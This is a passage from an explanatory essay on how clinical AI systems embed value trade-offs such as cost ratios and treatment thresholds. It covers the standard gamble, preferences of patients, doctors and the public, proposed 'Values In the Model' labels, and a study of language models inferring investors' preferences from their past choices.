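Yu and colleagues argue that even simple medical formulas contain value judgements, such as the equation that estimates kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. If they are right, an evaluator who accepts whatever ratio the model came with can't assume that it reflects only medical evidence. The equation's developers chose whose data to fit, and most of the participants were Black or white. They also chose to match a more laborious direct measurement as closely as possible. Other people chose the cut-offs at which a patient qualifies for a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result for race, which made it more accurate but, according to critics, could delay a transplant. A national task force eventually recommended an equation without race. People had to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairer access,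 because data could only show how accurate each version was.

People's values can enter a language model at more points. Its developers choose and filter the training text, hire people to write sample answers, and hire others to rank the model's answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, learned from about 40 contractors whom the company had screened for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. Hospitals then add their own instructions. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the fourteen-year-old's growth hormone case three times, as his doctor, his insurer and his parents, and its assessment of the risks and benefits changed with the role.

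This doesn't mean that anyone at the company chose a cost ratio. Presumably nobody asked the 40 contractors how many needless hospital trips are worth one missed heart attack. The default ratios in the triage study varied with the reasoning setting and look like by-products of training, so there is little reason to treat them as the standard.

### Asking the patient

The patient's trade-off is the most obvious one to match, because she lives with the result. *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2022) supports this view. Few patients have a number in mind for how much worse one kind of error is than another, but researchers can work one out by asking simpler questions.

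The best-known method is the standard gamble. The interviewer asks the person to choose between living in some state of health for certain and a gamble that leads to either normal health or death. The interviewer changes the odds until the person has no preference, and the chance of normal health at that point is the utility of the state.

A question about needless hospital trips needs a worst outcome milder than death, since hardly anyone would accept even a small chance of dying to avoid an afternoon in a waiting room. Suppose the best outcome for a caller with chest pain is staying at home with nothing wrong, which gets a utility of 1. The worst is staying at home with a heart attack and ending up with a permanently weak heart, which gets 0. The interviewer offers her a choice between a needless trip for certain and a gamble with a 99% chance of the best outcome and a 1% chance of the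 worst. She takes the gamble. When the chance of the best outcome is 80%, she prefers the trip, and at 93% she can't choose. The interviewer then repeats the questions with a heart attack that the hospital treats in time as the certain option.

| Outcome | Gamble she finds equally good | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| At home, nothing wrong | (best outcome) | 1 |
| Needless trip | 93% best, 7% worst | 0.93 |
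| Heart attack, treated in time | 70% best, 30% worst | 0.70 |
| Heart attack, missed | (worst outcome) | 0 |

A false alarm costs her 1 − 0.93 = 0.07, and a missed event costs her 0.70 − 0 = 0.70. Her cost ratio is 10, and she should go to hospital when her risk is above 9.1%. (Dividing 1 by 0.07 would give about 14, but that counts the harm a heart attack does even with prompt treatment as if missing it had caused all of it.)

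Small changes in her answers can shift her threshold a lot. If she had settled at 95% for the needless trip, her ratio would be 14 and her threshold 6.7%. At 90%, the ratio would be 7 and the threshold 12.5%.

The time trade-off involves no chance and asks how many years in good health would be worth as much as a longer period in worse health. Someone who thinks eight healthy years are as good as ten years with a weak heart gives that state a utility of 0.8. The same person might accept at most a 5% risk of death for a cure, which would make the utility 0.95 in a standard gamble. The loss from a weak heart is then 0.2 by one method and 0.05 by the other, a fourfold difference. The gamble suits the threshold formula better in principle, because expected-utility theory is based on utilities that reflect the person's attitude to risk. Yu and colleagues warn that such methods are sensitive to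 framing, hard to scale and mostly limited to controlled studies.

Doctors can ask a shorter question about one treatment. *Low bleeding acceptance is associated with increased death risk* describes asking people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, how many major bleeds they would endure to prevent one major stroke. The answer can be used directly in the threshold formula that Djulbegovic and colleagues derived for anticoagulants. Suppose a drug causes a major bleed in 2% of patients a year and prevents two-thirds of strokes. A patient who would accept one bleed per stroke prevented should take it if her yearly stroke risk is above 3%, while a patient who would accept twelve should take it if her risk is above 0.25%.

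Patients who would accept fewer than four bleeds had more strokes and deaths during long-term follow-up, while patients who would accept up to twelve did not bleed more. The researchers suggest that education could make patients more accepting of bleeding and improve their prognosis, probably because they would take the drug more reliably. The study was observational, and patients who fear bleeding may differ from others in ways it did not measure. Still, some patients' ratios may rest on a mistaken idea of the danger. An evaluator who uses patients' trade-offs as the standard should therefore use those of informed patients, and informing them is usually a doctor's job.

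### Doctors, institutions, guidelines and the public

Doctors have seen what happens after a missed emergency, and most patients have not. Researchers give both groups the same paired choices. In *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, 152 patients and 164 physicians made such choices about anticoagulants. The patients considered a disabling stroke 16 times as important as a non-major but clinically relevant bleed, and 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull. The physicians weighed these outcomes differently. A model that matched one group's weights exactly would look misaligned to an evaluator who used the other's.

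A hospital or insurer can take account of things that the doctor and patient may not see, such as the queue for the scanner, but it can also have interests of its own. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026) imagines a 60-year-old man with low back pain. One AI system, built for a hospital that earns a fee for each service, recommends a scan to rule out rare but serious causes. Another, tuned by an insurer, recommends waiting and physical therapy. Both recommendations are clinically defensible, and the patient would have no way of telling that money had influenced them.

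An advantage of guidelines is that anyone can read them and object. An evaluator can calculate the ratio from a guideline's treatment threshold, as *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* does for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. A suggested threshold for starting treatment is a 7.5% risk of cardiovascular disease, which implies that missing a future case is about 12 times as bad as treating someone who would have stayed well. The calculation assumes that the risk calculator is well calibrated. The guideline panel may also have considered the price of the drug or the typical patient, so the threshold may not reflect anyone's view of how bad a heart attack is.

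The case for matching the public's trade-off is strongest when patients compete for something scarce, such as ambulances. To measure the public's preferences, researchers send questionnaires to a random sample and calculate average utilities for common health states. They can also bring people together, for example with the nominal group technique, in which participants write down their preferences alone, share and discuss them, and then vote.

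Yu and colleagues point to the limits of voting, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 work. The problem is milder when the vote is about a single cost ratio. Each voter likes a threshold less the further it lies from her own, so the median voter's threshold beats any other in a two-way vote. When the vote is about length of life, independence and money together, the majority's preferences can be cyclic. In either case, the result may be far from what a particular patient wants. Yu and colleagues see applying a group's utilities to one person as a question of autonomy.

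### Disagreement within each group

Matching the model to doctors' judgment does not settle the trade-off, because doctors disagree with each other. Goldberg and colleagues describe a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia. She refuses nutritional supplements and has not eaten more over 24 hours, but her weight has been stable since admission. Clinicians split almost evenly on whether to place a feeding tube against her will, with 47% emphasizing the duty to protect her autonomy and 53% the duty to prevent imminent harm. Fourteen language models also disagreed, with answers ranging from forcing the tube to respecting her refusal or waiting, and some raised legal liability.

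The clinicians may disagree about facts as well as values. Two clinicians could agree on how much danger would justify overriding a refusal but disagree about how much danger the patient is in or whether her illness has impaired her judgement. Asking each for the probability that she will die without the tube would show how much of the disagreement is about facts.

The 25 physicians showed low agreement on the 50 ethical dilemmas discussed earlier (a kappa of 0.24), according to the revised account of that study, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026). How much a model's answers varied between runs was almost unrelated to how divided the physicians were (the correlation was near zero on average).

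The models' explanations were more balanced than their choices, and on average mentioned 86% of the values on each side of a case. The 12 models' priorities differed from each other about as much as the physicians' did, but that variety does not help a patient who consults only one model. Chandak and colleagues consider using a jury of several models instead, but choosing the members and deciding how to count their votes would also be value judgements.

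One proposal is that a model's answers should match the distribution of human answers. If doctors are evenly split between two treatments, the model would recommend each about half the time. This could make sense for a model that simulates a population. But if the model advises patients, two patients with identical priorities could get opposite advice by chance.

### Labels for a model's values

Goldberg and colleagues propose disclosing a clinical AI tool's values instead of setting a single standard for them. Their "Values In the Model" label would accompany the tool much as a nutrition label accompanies food. A hospital could see from the label whether the tool leans towards intervention or waiting, whether it puts autonomy above preventing harm, and whether it tends to save resources. The label would separate values about allocation, such as those reflecting a payer's business model,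 from values about the care of one patient.

Developers would declare on the label any viewpoint they had deliberately built in, and independent tests would supply the rest of the information. For the tests, patients, clinicians, insurers, ethicists and others would answer a large library of cases in which values conflict. The label could then show, for example, that a tool agrees with most insurers but not with most patients. The test designers would have to update the cases regularly, because published ones tend to end up in training data. A logging system would record what the tool does in real use.

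Basu offers his pilot study as a prototype of what such labels would contain. In it, GPT-5.2 rated the aggressiveness of its own recommendation 4 out of 5 in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, so a single figure for the model would have misled users in both specialties. Each rating comes from one answer about one patient. In the diagnosis tasks, fitted cost ratios also changed when the prompt did, so a label would describe the tool only as the tester had configured it, and a hospital that rewrote the instructions would need a new test.

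A label also doesn't tell a patient how much to discount the advice of a tool that favours intervention. A more useful label would give the tool's cost ratio for a particular decision, such as referring someone with chest pain, and show how closely the tool follows a different ratio when a user states one. Basu reports the proposal's conclusion that no existing organization has the combined expertise in AI, medicine and ethics to run the scheme.

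### Who makes the final choice

A system could report a probability and leave the decision to the user, so that each person can apply their own ratio. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* argues that in counselling and shared decisions a continuous estimate of risk is more useful than a category such as "high risk", which has a threshold built into it. The evaluator would mainly have to check whether the probabilities are right, and most of the models in the triage study had trouble getting these right.

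A frightened caller may not know what to do with a "20%" risk of a heart attack. The model can help by adding that, at this risk, going to hospital is worth it if she thinks missing a heart attack is more than four times as bad as a wasted trip. Judging this is easier for her than coming up with a ratio herself, but the model still influences her through the outcomes it mentions and how it describes them. Some systems also have to act without asking anybody, such as bank software that must either let a payment through or stop it.

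Another design has the model follow a stated institutional policy. The hospital publishes a ratio for each kind of decision, and the model applies it to everyone. Patients in the same condition get the same advice, and an auditor can check the model against a written number. But the hospital may choose a ratio that suits its budget, or its average patient rather than the one on the phone. Publishing the ratio partly addresses this, since outsiders can criticize it, and letting patients override it helps more, provided they know they can.

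Such a policy needs evidence about local priorities. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposes an international study of clinical decisions, with triage as the motivating example. It would collect both the decisions clinicians make and the ones they think they ought to make, which matters because records of practice also reflect habits, haste and financial incentives. Goldberg and colleagues object to training models on more health records for the same reason. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* describes plans to test models against the decisions of communities in rural India and in Chinese and American cities, and to see whether developers can adjust the models to local values.

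### Inferring preferences from past choices

A third design learns the user's priorities by watching what she chooses. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, tested this on simulated investors, who split a budget between two assets. Each asset pays out in one of two equally likely situations. A formula determined every investor's choices:

utility = (1 / (2 + β)) × u(better payoff) + ((1 + β) / (2 + β)) × u(worse payoff)

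The function u represents ordinary risk aversion, and β represents disappointment aversion, an extra concern about the worse result. The worse payoff gets 1 + β times as much weight as the better one, so an investor with a β of 0.9 weights it nearly twice as heavily. The researchers showed each model 1, 5, 25 or 125 of an investor's past choices, but not the formula, and asked for recommendations on 25 new budgets. Because the researchers knew the formula, they could calculate the best answer for that investor.

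For an investor whose preferences were close to the median in an earlier experiment with real people, GPT-5's recommendations were within about 5% of the best allocation after it saw five past choices, and seeing 120 more brought no improvement. Across investors, it learned risk aversion fairly well, especially when it was strong, but mostly failed to learn disappointment aversion. When investors had little risk aversion but disliked disappointment, its recommendations drifted towards an even split over a wide range of prices. Gemini learned best about investors with high disappointment aversion, and Claude learned across the widest range of investors.

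The main measure compares the error after 125 choices with the error after five, so a model that was already accurate after five appears to have learned nothing. This makes some of GPT-5's failures look worse than they are. But three standard machine-learning methods improved consistently on the same data, so the choices contained information that GPT-5 missed. An adviser that overlooks how much a user fears the worst outcome would give poor advice on medical decisions.

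The simulated investors also never made mistakes, and they made many similar choices, whereas hardly anyone has decided 125 times whether to go to hospital with chest pain. The few decisions on record may reflect a lack of insurance or transport, and a model that learned from them would advise a poor patient to keep staying at home. Kim and colleagues note that their test also works with real clients whose choices are biased, since it can measure agreement with whatever they chose. But a high-stakes adviser that agreed with its clients in this way could repeat their errors.

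Kim and colleagues first circulated this work in 2024 under the title *Learning to Be Homo Economicus*. They now advise that a system ask the user for more information, or fall back on a conservative recommendation, when its inferences are unstable. Newer systems ask by design. Tiwari's system keeps a running estimate of what the user cares about and updates it from several kinds of question, including comparisons, rules and free text. It stores categorical preferences separately because a numerical weight can't express them. For example, a patient who refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds is ruling them out regardless of the benefit. For patients who can no longer speak for themselves, Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 a personalized program to predict what they would have wanted. Nobody could check its predictions with the patient, so they would need much stronger evidence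 than a shopping assistant's do.

### Whether any ratio is indefensible

*Three myths* claims that usually no threshold is optimal in every setting, because a plausible threshold depends on the clinical context. This does not imply that every ratio is acceptable.

A cost ratio of 0.1 for chest pain means staying at home unless the risk of a heart attack is above 91%. A hospice patient who dreads spending her last weeks on a ward might choose that ratio after careful thought, and a good doctor would respect her choice. Whether a ratio is defensible therefore depends on whom it is applied to as well as on its value. A telephone service could not defend applying a ratio of 0.1 to every caller, since almost none of them would agree to it.

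At the other extreme, a ratio of 1,000 puts the threshold at about 0.1%. In the earlier example of 1,000 callers, even the safest had an estimated risk of 0.2%, so the service would send all of them to hospital, 900 needlessly. The emergency department would fill up, and people with real emergencies would wait longer. Someone who defends this ratio is ignoring the harm to those other patients.

Some ratios are wrong because of where they come from. For example, a model might apply a higher threshold to uninsured patients when nothing about their condition or wishes explains the difference. A ratio based on a factual mistake, such as greatly overestimating how often a drug causes bleeding, is also no longer valid once the person learns the facts. These objections apply whichever standard the evaluator has chosen.

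Physicians reviewed 110 draft cases for Chandak and colleagues' study and rejected 60, partly to make sure that both options were clinically plausible. The divided votes on the remaining 50 show that reasonable doctors differ about hard cases, but because the cases were screened this way, the votes do not show that doctors would accept any trade-off.

An evaluator can therefore work with a range of ratios. *The continuous net benefit* notes that researchers usually judge cardiovascular risk models at thresholds between 0% and 20%, and it uses 5% to 20%, which corresponds to ratios from 19 to 4, in one of its own analyses. At a 30% risk, everyone in that range should choose a statin, so a model that advises against it has made an error. At 12%, a statin is right only for people whose ratio is above about 7, and the evaluator should check whether the model asks about the patient's priorities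 or states the ratio it assumed. The evaluator should also justify the range, because it began as a research convention, and the paper attributes most of the variation in thresholds to differences in how much statins lower each person's risk.
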